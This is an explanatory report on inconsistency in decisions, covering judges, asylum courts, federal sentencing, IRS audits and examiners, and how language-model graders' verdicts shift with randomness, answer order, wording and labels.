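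Fischman checked the bounds on the Supreme Court, where all the justices normally vote on the same cases. Between the 2000 and 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62% of the time. Those rates are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and the two justices actually disagreed in 41%. The 33-point gap between their rates understated their disagreement because in 4% of cases Thomas cast the liberal vote and Ginsburg the conservative one. Thomas and Ginsburg are near opposite ends of a left–right scale, so a shared ranking of cases is more plausible for them than for most pairs of judges.

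*Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, finds that judges disagree on at least 17% of appeals, two and a half times the minimum estimated by existing methods. These cases pass through more than one stage of decision, which the study uses to learn more about how judges' choices overlap. Only 14% of appeals succeed on average, and two judges who each approved 14% at random would disagree on about 24%, so even the new minimum is a large amount of disagreement. The study also rejects the assumption that generous judges approve every appeal that strict judges approve.

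If each case has one right answer, inconsistency also implies a minimum error rate. Whenever judges A and B disagree, one of them is wrong. They disagree on at least 30% of cases, so their error rates average at least 15%. But the law may leave some cases open, meaning a judge can lawfully decide either way. If 30 of the 100 cases are open, A and B could disagree on exactly those cases and never make a mistake. The disagreement could therefore come from errors, open cases, or both. Fischman's method cannot settle which, but it rules out the view that the law nearly always has a right answer and judges rarely miss it.

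### Sentences in 30 cities

In 2019, the U.S. Sentencing Commission warned that federal sentences increasingly depended on the judge. It based this warning on *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices*, its study of 413 judges in 30 cities. The study covers 143,589 cases from January 2005 to September 2017 and includes only judges who imposed at least 50 of the sentences in one of its three periods.

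The Commission measured how far each sentence was from the bottom of the guideline range, as a percentage. If the range started at 63 months and the judge gave 39, the difference was −38.1%. The Commission averaged these percentages for each judge and compared the result with the average for the judge's city. It preferred percentages to months because a judge who happens to be assigned many drug traffickers will give longer sentences than an equally severe colleague.

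The Commission left about half of all cases in the 30 cities out of the study. It excluded cases in which judges had little real choice, either because a mandatory minimum was at least as high as the bottom of the guideline range or because the defendant got a reduction for helping prosecutors or under a "fast-track" programme for quick guilty pleas. It also excluded cases for which the percentage would have been hard to interpret: mandatory terms that run after another sentence, certain cases involving life sentences, and guideline ranges that start below ten months. Finally, it dropped cases with incomplete records.

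| Percentage points | Jan 2005–Dec 2007 | Dec 2007–Sept 2011 | Oct 2011–Sept 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between harshest and most lenient judge, average city | 18.2 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Standard deviation among judges, average city | 5.8 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Gap in Chicago | 31.6 | 42.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard deviation in Chicago | 7.9 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Gap in Oklahoma City | 32.1 | 14.8 | 6.9 |
| Standard deviation in Oklahoma City | 10.2 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

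The bottom of the guideline range averages about 60 months nationally. At that level, a gap of 27.6 points amounts to almost 17 months in prison, and a standard deviation of 8.3 points to 5 months. The standard deviation is the better guide to what most defendants face, because the gap depends on only two judges. The gap also tends to grow when a court gains judges, and the number of judges in the Chicago figures rose from 18 to 24.

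Between the first and last periods, the gap grew in 25 of the 30 cities, and the standard deviation grew in 23 of the 27 cities with enough judges to calculate one. Most of the growth came before 2011. Chance probably does not explain the trend. It makes the averages of equally severe judges differ a little, but the differences should shrink as each judge hears more cases, and in Chicago the average number of cases per judge rose from about 74 to 123.

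Oklahoma City is an exception. Its judges went from sentencing 0.7% below the guideline minimum on average to 19.3% below it, but they became much more consistent with one another. Chicago's judges also moved further below the minimum, from 10.1% to 28.1%, but became less consistent. Oklahoma City had only six or seven judges in the study, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. It does show that judges can become more lenient than the guidelines without becoming less consistent.

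Like other comparisons of averages, the study is good evidence of level noise but misses most pattern noise. It also misses disagreements over facts that set the guideline range, such as the quantity of drugs, because the Commission compared each sentence with the range the judge had determined.

The exclusions create another problem, because Fischman's method requires that a case's inclusion not depend on which judge heard it. The Commission removed many cases with mandatory minimums to limit the influence of prosecutors. But some prosecutors add a charge that carries a mandatory minimum when they learn that a lenient judge has the case. If prosecutors do this more often with lenient judges, the remaining cases are no longer a random sample of what each judge received.

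All three periods also come after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, so the study does not cover the years when they were binding. Some judges retired and others arrived between periods. The Commission measured distance from the guidelines, so its figures do not show whether harsh or lenient judges came closer to the right sentence.

TRAC has more recent figures, based on sentences that 873 judges gave to 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the highest and lowest median sentences among judges were at least 16 months apart. The gap was zero in seven courthouses and more than 60 months in five.

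TRAC's *Prison Sentencing Patterns for Drug Offenses in U.S. District Courts* (2023) covers drug sentences in 40 courthouses from July 2018 to June 2023. In San Diego, the 17 judges' median sentences ranged from 13 to 77.5 months. TRAC's 2012 study found a difference of only 12 months there. In Tucson, the five judges' medians were all between 17 and 24 months. These figures are cruder than the Commission's because they do not adjust for the guideline range or exclude mandatory minimums, and they include judges with as few as 30 drug sentences. An extreme median may therefore partly reflect an unusual set of cases.

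### Asylum before and after the mass departures

Differences among asylum judges are far larger. Fischman applied his bounds to 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants in the New York immigration court in 2003. He used a single court, year and nationality to make the judges' caseloads as similar as possible. He also left out claims that people first raised while facing deportation, because many of those applicants were in detention and the court may not have assigned their cases at random.

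Among the 27 judges with at least 50 of these cases, the strictest granted 2% and the most generous 89%, with the others spread fairly evenly between them. Fischman estimated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree on 28.8% to 51.7% of claims. Allowing for sampling error lowers the minimum to 26.6%. If every claim had one right answer, the judges got at least 20% of them wrong. If the law left a fifth of the claims open, they still got at least 10% wrong.

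The range was just as wide two decades later. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) compares judges over the six years to August 2025. In San Francisco, one judge granted 97.1% of claims and another 4.8%. In New York, rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. By Fischman's formula, the two San Francisco judges would have disagreed on between 92% and 98% of claims if they had decided the same ones.

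They may not have heard the same kinds of claims, however. TRAC warns that some judges handle specialised dockets, and that applicants' nationality and access to lawyers affect the results. Its judge-by-judge reports include figures on nationality and representation so that readers can check. The figures also cover six years, and a judge who decided most cases in 2021 worked under different policies from one who started in 2024.

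TRAC counts only cases that a judge decided on the merits. Fischman found that applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim when they drew a strict judge, so he counted those cases as refusals. Leaving them out makes the remaining claims no longer comparable between strict and generous judges, even if the court assigned claims at random.

Large courts tend to have wider ranges of denial rates because they have more judges who might be unusual. San Francisco had 50 judges in TRAC's 2024 comparison and New York had 79. But size does not fully explain the ranges. El Paso and Tucson each had five judges, but denial rates differed by 66 points among the judges in El Paso and 16 among those in Tucson. New York's range was already 82 points in 2007, when the court had fewer than half as many judges.

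The asylum grant rate fell from above 50% earlier in Joe Biden's presidency to 32% by the end of it. In June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges granted 5.5% of asylum cases and denied 94.1%. The remaining 0.4% received some other kind of protection or relief.

Part of the change came from replacing judges. In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges resigned or were fired by the Trump administration, about 38% of the 735 serving at the end of fiscal 2024. In 2026, 192 new permanent judges and 53 temporary ones joined. But judges who stayed also denied more of their cases. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, and three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. Their denial rates rose by 33 points on average. Random assignment does not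 help explain this rise, because the claims and the government's policies may also have changed between those years.

When judges refuse nearly every claim, they can rarely disagree about the outcome. If a share g of judges would grant a particular claim, the chance that two randomly chosen judges would decide it differently is 2g(1 − g). Averaged over all claims, this chance cannot exceed 2G(1 − G), where G is the overall grant rate. In August 2024 the grant rate was 38.2%, so two random judges could have disagreed on up to 47% of claims. At June 2026's rate of 5.5%, they could disagree on at most about 10%, however much their views on asylum differed.

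A few unusual judges could still keep the range wide. If one judge in twenty granted every claim and the rest granted none, the overall grant rate would be 5% and the range would be 100 points, but most pairs of judges would agree on every claim. The typical difference between judges must shrink as the grant rate approaches zero, even if the gap between the two most extreme judges does not.

This greater consistency doesn't show whether the decisions became more accurate. If 40 of every 100 applicants qualify for asylum, a court that grants 6 of every 100 claims refuses at least 34 people who qualify. If only 6 qualify, the same court might decide every claim correctly. The judges would agree equally often in both situations. Fischman gives the extreme example of a court whose two judges both decide every case wrongly. Appointing a third judge who is always right would make that court less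 consistent but more accurate.

### How much evasion tax examiners find

The IRS does not assign returns to tax examiners at random, so researchers need another way to separate the examiner's effect from the return's. In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, Feinstein (1991) used a statistical model to do this. He analyzed 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985, drawn from four districts, that the IRS had audited to measure how much tax people evade. In each year, 43 examiners had at least 15 cases, enough to estimate their individual effects.

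The raw differences were very large. Some examiners found evasion on only 25% of their returns, and others on more than 90%. But an examiner who found little may have had honest taxpayers, and one who found something on every return may have missed most of what was there. Feinstein's model therefore has two parts:

- The amount of evasion depends on the taxpayer's income, tax rate, occupation and other characteristics, plus chance. It cannot fall below zero.
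- The share of that evasion found depends on the examiner, the examiner's grade and the complexity of the return, plus chance. It must lie between 0 and 1.

The amount of evasion the IRS detects is the total evasion multiplied by the share the examiner finds. Feinstein chose the estimates that made the observed audit results most likely. The average examiner found about half of the evasion. In a version of the model that allowed examiners to look harder at returns with more evasion, examiners' average detection rates ranged from about 40% to 70%. On a return with $10,000 of unreported income, the examiner with the lowest rate would find about $4,000 on average, and the one with the highest would find about $7,000.

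This difference between examiners is level noise. The share each examiner found also varied from return to return, with a standard deviation of around 25 percentage points. Some of that variation may be pattern or occasion noise, but some evasion is also harder to find. Examiners' findings are also biased downward, because nearly all examiners miss some evasion and, under the model's assumptions, they never find evasion that did not occur.

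The estimated differences between examiners are more trustworthy than the average detection rate. Suppose that audits find evasion on 30% of returns. The result would be the same if 50% of taxpayers evaded and examiners caught 60% of them, or if 60% evaded and examiners caught 50%. Feinstein acknowledges that his model can separate these possibilities only by making assumptions about how evasion and detection work. In effect, it uses the best examiners as the standard for measuring the rest.

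An independent check supports the average. In a 1976 study, the IRS had examiners with extra information re-examine returns and found considerable evasion that the original audits had missed. From this, it estimated total unpaid tax for 1987 at $84.9 billion, close to Feinstein's $83.7 billion. There is no similar check on the differences between examiners, and one result looks unstable. Senior examiners found less evasion than junior ones in 1982 (37% against 50%) but more in 1985 (52% against 34%). Feinstein suggests that senior examiners improved, but the model may have failed to separate their skill from the difficulty of their cases.

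### Who gets audited

The IRS now uses computers for much of the work of choosing which returns to examine. A program that applies the same rules to every return has no level or occasion noise, because identical returns always get the same score, but it can still produce large disparities.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not know taxpayers' race, so its selection program could not have used race directly.

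The researchers did not know taxpayers' race either, so they used each person's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. These probabilities are often wrong for individuals, and the mistakes could distort a simple comparison of audit rates. The researchers therefore give a range, with a lower and an upper limit for the true difference. For some taxpayers, they could match the tax data to records of self-reported race, and the matched data supported the assumptions behind the limits.

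Most of the racial disparity in audit rates comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and moderate-income workers through the tax system. The IRS audits EITC claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. That explains only part of the disparity, because Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. Black claimants did not owe more unpaid tax, and when Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax, Black claimants still had higher audit rates at every level.

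To find out why, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing returns to audit. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, because ordinary audit records cover only returns that the IRS chose under its existing rules. The random audits show what an audit would find on all kinds of returns, so the researchers could estimate which claimants the IRS would have picked if it had pursued a different goal.

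The simulated program selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others when it looked for people who had claimed too much in refundable credits, and at a lower rate when it looked for the largest total amount of unpaid tax. The IRS has said publicly that its main program for EITC audits has the first of these goals.

A program's goal affects which taxpayers it picks. Suppose one taxpayer hides most of their business income and leaves $9,000 of tax unpaid, including $3,000 of excess credit. Another wrongly claims a child and gets $4,000 of excess credit. A program that looks for excess credits picks the second taxpayer, while one that looks for all unpaid tax picks the first. In the real data, the EITC claimants with the most unpaid tax were often business owners and were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

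The IRS had practical reasons for focusing on credits. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, that EITC audits are narrow and quick and that the credit has a high rate of improper payments. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that pursuing total unpaid tax would recover more money with the same number of audits, though each audit would cost more because business income is harder to check. The disparity is systematic either way, but whether all of it is bias depends on what one thinks an audit is for. The program repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake if the aim is to recover unpaid tax, whereas part of the disparity follows from accurately pursuing the aim if it is to stop excess credits.

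Black claimants' higher rate of excess credits explains only part of the difference in audit rates. The program's predictions also seem to have been less accurate for them. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes how the program checks returns against a government register of child-support cases and a database that links newborn children to their parents. The program then scores suspicious returns and selects those with the highest scores until it has enough audits. Gaps in such data can make an eligible parent look suspicious, and the IRS has found that records of Social Security numbers are missing more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

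GAO found other weaknesses. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. Under certain conditions, a return that broke more rules could get a lower score than one that broke fewer. The IRS judged the program mainly by how few audits left the return unchanged, and it counted an audit as a success if the taxpayer never replied. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the program's audits ended without a reply, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Because the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it may have learned to select people who don't answer letters. IRS officials disputed how much this matters, saying that unanswered audits overstate noncompliance to a similar degree for Black and other taxpayers.

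### What the IRS has changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparity in 2023, and the agency has since changed how it selects EITC returns for audit. It introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and cut the number of these audits. It also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing records on parents, with more success for mothers than for fathers.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, describes two further experiments. One tests a machine-learning model that would replace the existing rules for finding ineligible claims. The other, which began in August 2024, looks for doubtful business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or other refundable credits. This second experiment follows the suggestion by Elzayn and colleagues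 that auditing more complex returns could raise more money while reducing the disparity.

Cutting all EITC audits evenly would shrink the difference in audit rates between Black claimants and others, but not the ratio. Suppose that the IRS audits 3% of Black claimants and 1% of others. If it halves both rates, to 1.5% and 0.5%, the difference falls from two percentage points to one, but Black claimants are still three times as likely to be audited. To reduce that ratio, the IRS has to change which claimants it selects.

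It is not yet clear whether the new scoring model reduces the disparity. GAO reports that in a trial, the model chose largely different returns from the old one, and fewer of its audits ended with no change. But like the old model, it selected many people who did not reply or did not send enough evidence. In the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), an advisory group found the changes promising but did not have the data to judge whether they would reduce the disparity.

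GAO still lists all six of its recommendations as open, including those to report unanswered audits separately and to review the program for racial and other biases. The IRS replies on that list date from January 2025. The IRS told TIGTA that it had done a preliminary analysis of racial disparities under the new scoring model, but that it was too early to report results because most of the audits were still under way. TIGTA also found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

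## How much a model grader's verdict depends on order, wording and chance

Inconsistency is much easier to measure in model graders than in judges. Researchers can submit the same answer to a grader fifty times, swap the order of two answers, or reword the grader's instructions, and count how often the verdict changes.

### Repeating the same call

A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At any temperature above 0, a grader that only slightly favours one answer will sometimes choose the other. This variation is occasion noise, and the mistakes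 it causes are fresh errors.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each grade the same material three times with identical instructions. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works with more than two sets of ratings.

| Grader | Is this summary accurate? | Which conversation is better? |
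|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the conversations.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used far more repeats. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1. The flip rate is the share of those 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but few questions were close to that. Each grader gave the same verdict all 50 times on about a third of the questions, and had a flip rate above 20% on eight others. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict came up only 44% of the time, which is less than half because it could also declare a tie.

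The graders would probably flip less often on ordinary pairs, because Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality. The order of the two answers also changed at random between repeats, so some of the flips may be order effects.

Developers can reduce occasion noise by repeating the call and taking a majority vote. Yagubyan used the majority winner of 50 votes as the reference and simulated how often fewer votes would pick the same winner. A single vote did so 86.6% of the time.

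| Questions | Votes needed for a 90% match | Votes needed for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate under 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, three votes would match the reference about 95% of the time. Reaching that rate takes 11 votes because the flips are concentrated in the hard questions. When a grader picks one of two answers 55% of the time, the majority of 11 votes favors that answer only 63% of the time.

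This test compared verdicts with the grader's own usual verdict, which may be wrong. Haldar and Hockenmaier instead compared verdicts with human labels, and found that the majority verdict of three runs was somewhat more accurate than a single run. On the summaries, Youden's J rose from 0.18 to 0.23 for Llama 3.1, from 0.40 to 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.59 to 0.61 for Qwen 3. These gains are small compared with the remaining errors, so the graders probably repeated most of their mistakes from run to run.

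Scores also vary by chance. When Yagubyan's graders scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10, repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points on average with one grader and 0.36 with the other, so a single score of 8 for one answer and 9 for the other is weak evidence that the second is better. Chance accounted for 45% of the variance in scores. That share would be smaller on a test that included some bad answers, because the answers here averaged more than 9 out of 10.

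### Why temperature zero does not remove all the variation

A grader often gives different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, where it should repeat itself exactly. The main reason is that computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of an addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Language models keep more digits than this but add up very many terms. Companies process many users' requests together in batches, and a different batch can change the order in which the chips add the terms.

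Rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one ranks higher. If the grader explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, one different token early on can lead to a different explanation and a different verdict.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) measured how much verdicts still vary when the instructions stay the same, by running five graders five times each on 100 samples. The runs agreed with a kappa of 0.89 at a temperature just above 0, but only 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Norman and colleagues found similar stability at temperature 0. Across 17 graders, test-retest reliability averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder test whose items have objectively correct answers.

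In Yagubyan's experiment, setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching. However, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one question. A grader that always picked the same position would also have a 50% flip rate if the order kept changing, as it did in the main experiment.

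Lowering the temperature makes a grader more predictable without making it more accurate. If a grader picks the wrong answer 60% of the time at temperature 1, it will probably pick it nearly every time at temperature 0. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that their graders were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate with random sampling turned off than in an average single run with it on. They conclude that turning it off hurts performance, but the differences are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that it did not help.

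### The swap test

To find out whether order matters, researchers show a grader two answers, then show them again in reverse order. A grader passes this swap test if it picks the same answer both times. If it instead picks the answer in the same position both times, position decided the verdict. Many developers then record the two answers as a tie.

Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with 21 graders from nine companies and about 541,000 judgments. Every answer appeared once in each position, so a grader unaffected by position would choose the first answer half the time. The researchers defined position bias as the distance between one half and the share of judgments in which a grader chose the first answer. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose its favoured position about 69% of the time.

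| Grader | Test-retest reliability (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Verdicts changed by a swap (MT-Bench) | Verdicts changed by a swap (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
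| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent verdicts of any grader when calls were repeated, but it also had the largest position bias. Anyone who only repeated each call in the same order would have judged it the most reliable of the group. Its errors persist across repeats, so repeating calls in one order would not reveal them, however many times it was done.

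Order can affect a grader's verdicts even when its position bias is near zero. Kimi K2.5's bias was as small as Claude Opus 4.6's, but swapping the answers changed Kimi K2.5's verdict more than twice as often on MT-Bench and more than five times as often on JudgeBench. Some of those changes were due to chance, since Kimi K2.5's verdicts were also less consistent across repeated runs. The rest can cancel out in the average, because favouring the first answer in one pair offsets favouring the second in another.

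Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, showed that a grader's biases towards the first and second positions can cancel out on average. They tested three unnamed graders on five datasets. On one dataset, a grader preferred the same answer in both orders in only 37% of pairs. It favoured the first position in 30% and the second in 33%, so its average would have looked almost unbiased.

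We can compare these effects to the parts of noise by treating the grader as a separate judge for each order of the answers. A steady lean towards one position resembles level noise, because one "judge" is always more generous to answer X than the other judge is. A lean that changes direction from pair to pair resembles pattern noise and, as with real judges, comparing averages would not reveal it.

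Showing the grader each pair several times in both orders addresses the effects of both order and chance. Vardasbi and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after 24 calls, 12 in each order. They also found a way to use fewer calls. For nearly every pair, the verdict in at least one of the two orders was the same all 12 times. They suggest that a verdict is stable when position bias favors the answer the grader would otherwise choose, and can vary when the bias favors the other answer.

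Their method therefore asks once in each order and repeats this until one answer is ahead. Suppose X wins every time it comes first, and Y wins the first two times it comes first but loses the third. The count is 1–1, then 2–2, then 4–2, so the method picks X after six calls. This method was as accurate as 24 calls but needed only 3.1 to 9.4 on average, depending on the grader and the task. Easy pairs needed two calls, which left more calls for the difficult ones.

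### Close answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 graders on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a test of software development. They first repeated some of the comparisons three times at temperature 1 to measure how much verdicts varied by chance. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time, but it kept its verdict when the two answers were swapped on only 82% of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro was just as consistent on repeated comparisons but kept its verdict after a swap on only 62% of pairs. Chance therefore cannot explain most of the changes that followed a swap. Order seems to matter most when the two answers are similar in quality.

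Shi and colleagues then compared the swap test results with the gap in quality between the answers, measured by how far a model's win rate was from 50%. Graders passed the test more often when the gap was wide, while the length of the answers hardly mattered.

Part of this relationship comes from how the win rates were calculated. The researchers counted every failed swap test as a tie, which pulls win rates towards 50%. If a grader failed every swap test, all models would have a win rate of 50% and every gap would appear to be zero. The explanation is still plausible, since a slight preference for one position can decide only a close comparison. If it is correct, order effects would be a particular concern in training, where a grader often compares several answers from the same model.

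Graders are less consistent when they have more answers to compare. When Shi and colleagues asked graders to pick the best of three answers instead of two, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% to 68% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 70% to 34%.

### Rewording the instructions

A grader given new instructions behaves somewhat like a different judge. A change in wording that lowers every score resembles level noise, while one that raises some scores and lowers others resembles pattern noise. A developer who uses the same wording throughout will not see either effect.

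Subasic and colleagues tested five graders on 33 combinations of dataset and grading task, using five wordings of each set of instructions and a temperature near zero. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.9 when the wording stayed the same and averaged 0.40 when it changed. Graders were most stable when checking whether an answer was supported by the evidence provided (0.69) and less stable when checking whether it was correct (0.47). They were least stable when rating the overall quality of a reply in a conversation (0.26) or of an open-ended answer (0.28). More similar wordings did not produce more agreement, and no style of wording was reliably more stable than the others.

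Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to slightly different questions. One version asked whether a response was understandable, and another asked whether it was clear and easy to comprehend, which is a higher bar. People who compared pairs of instructions gave them an average score of 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task. But people who followed the same instructions were much less affected by the wording. Ten paid annotators rated 650 examples under the different wordings, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80.

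Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated the effect of wording from chance more carefully. They gave 25 graders 880 items, each under two wordings, and ran each wording twice. They subtracted the agreement between different wordings from the agreement between identical ones. For example, if a grader agrees with itself on 97% of items when the wording stays the same and on 90% when it changes, rewording lowers its agreement by seven percentage points. The researchers do not interpret this figure for graders that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time when the wording stays the same. Rewording has less room to lower such graders' agreement further, so they can look insensitive to wording merely because they are noisy.

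Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the loss exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for practical importance on only two of them. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came when graders rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It was still the largest after the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, so the number of options does not fully explain it. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones in the same family.

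Tests of how wording affects a grader are easy to get wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every grader look more sensitive to wording than it was. In Yagubyan's smaller test, rewording changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but each majority came from only 20 votes, so on the closest questions another 20 votes with the same wording could also have changed the result.

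### Labels, scales and the order of criteria

The labels given to responses can also affect a verdict. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, describes tests at the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, on about a dozen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across eight of them, graders picked "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Changing the label style could move such preferences by 5 to 10 percentage points, and labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced them by 4 to 7 points.

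The order of the criteria in a rubric had a smaller effect. The average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when graders assessed it last. Whether they assessed the criteria together or separately mattered more. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it was the only criterion, but 4 out of 5 when it scored the same argument on several criteria at once.

In Padolsey's most striking result, graders gave one text an average of 1.68 for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5, and the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E. If this difference held for other texts, it would resemble level noise, since one format would be consistently harsher. But the letter scale also listed the most sexist category first, so the switch from numbers to letters may not be the only cause.

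Telling graders to avoid position bias does not reliably reduce it. With one style of label, the instruction raised the rate at which they chose the second answer by more than 5 percentage points. With other labels, it had different effects.

### Scores and comparisons that contradict each other

A grader can also contradict itself without being asked the same question twice. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds of contradiction. One is a conflict between scores and comparisons, as when a grader scores X below Y but prefers X when it sees them together. The other is a conflict among the comparisons themselves, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

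Both counts include some milder cases. If a grader gives answers X and Y 4 out of 5 each but prefers X in a direct comparison, Wang and colleagues count a conflict, although X may be the better of two answers that both deserve a 4. They also count a contradiction when X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X beats Z. Most of the failures among comparisons involved ties like these. A careful human could do the same, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

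Their remedy uses information that a single verdict throws away. For scores, it works as follows:

- The grader scores the answer on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 5.
- The program reads the probability that the model assigned to each possible score, not just the score it wrote.
- The program averages the scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale.

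On a five-point scale, for instance, a grader might give one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the average scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

To compare two answers, the program asks the grader about them in both orders and adds up each answer's probabilities of winning. Suppose the grader gives X a 90% chance of winning when X comes first but only 30% when Y does. The usual method records a tie, because each answer won once. Adding the probabilities gives X 1.2 and Y 0.8, so X wins.

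| Grader | Conflicts between scores and comparisons | With the remedy | Sets of five answers with contradictory comparisons | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

A set of five answers contains ten groups of three, and the set counts as contradictory if any of those groups is, so the rate of contradiction is much lower for individual groups than for sets.

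The remedy reduces contradictions partly by reducing ties. It also made the grader's comparisons more accurate, raising the share that were correct from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. This matters because a grader could also avoid ties by guessing at the winners. Some of the gain, however, comes from the scoring, which counted a tie as a mistake whenever the reference named a winner. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not make available.

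### Disagreement among human graders

People disagree about the same material, so a model grader cannot match all of them. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that human graders gave the same verdict 83% of the time (alpha 0.48) and that Qwen 3 agreed with the humans 72% of the time (alpha 0.43). More recent models do better. Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders, and all but one matched the human verdict on at least 80% of the pairs in which the humans had a preference.

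Qwen 3's agreement with itself on MT-Bench was 0.56, only a little higher than the humans' agreement with one another. This comparison favors the grader because people differ in severity and in what they value, so their disagreement includes level and pattern noise. Three runs of one grader with the same instructions differ only by occasion noise. A fairer test would have the same person grade each conversation twice, but Haldar and Hockenmaier found no such data in the benchmarks they used.

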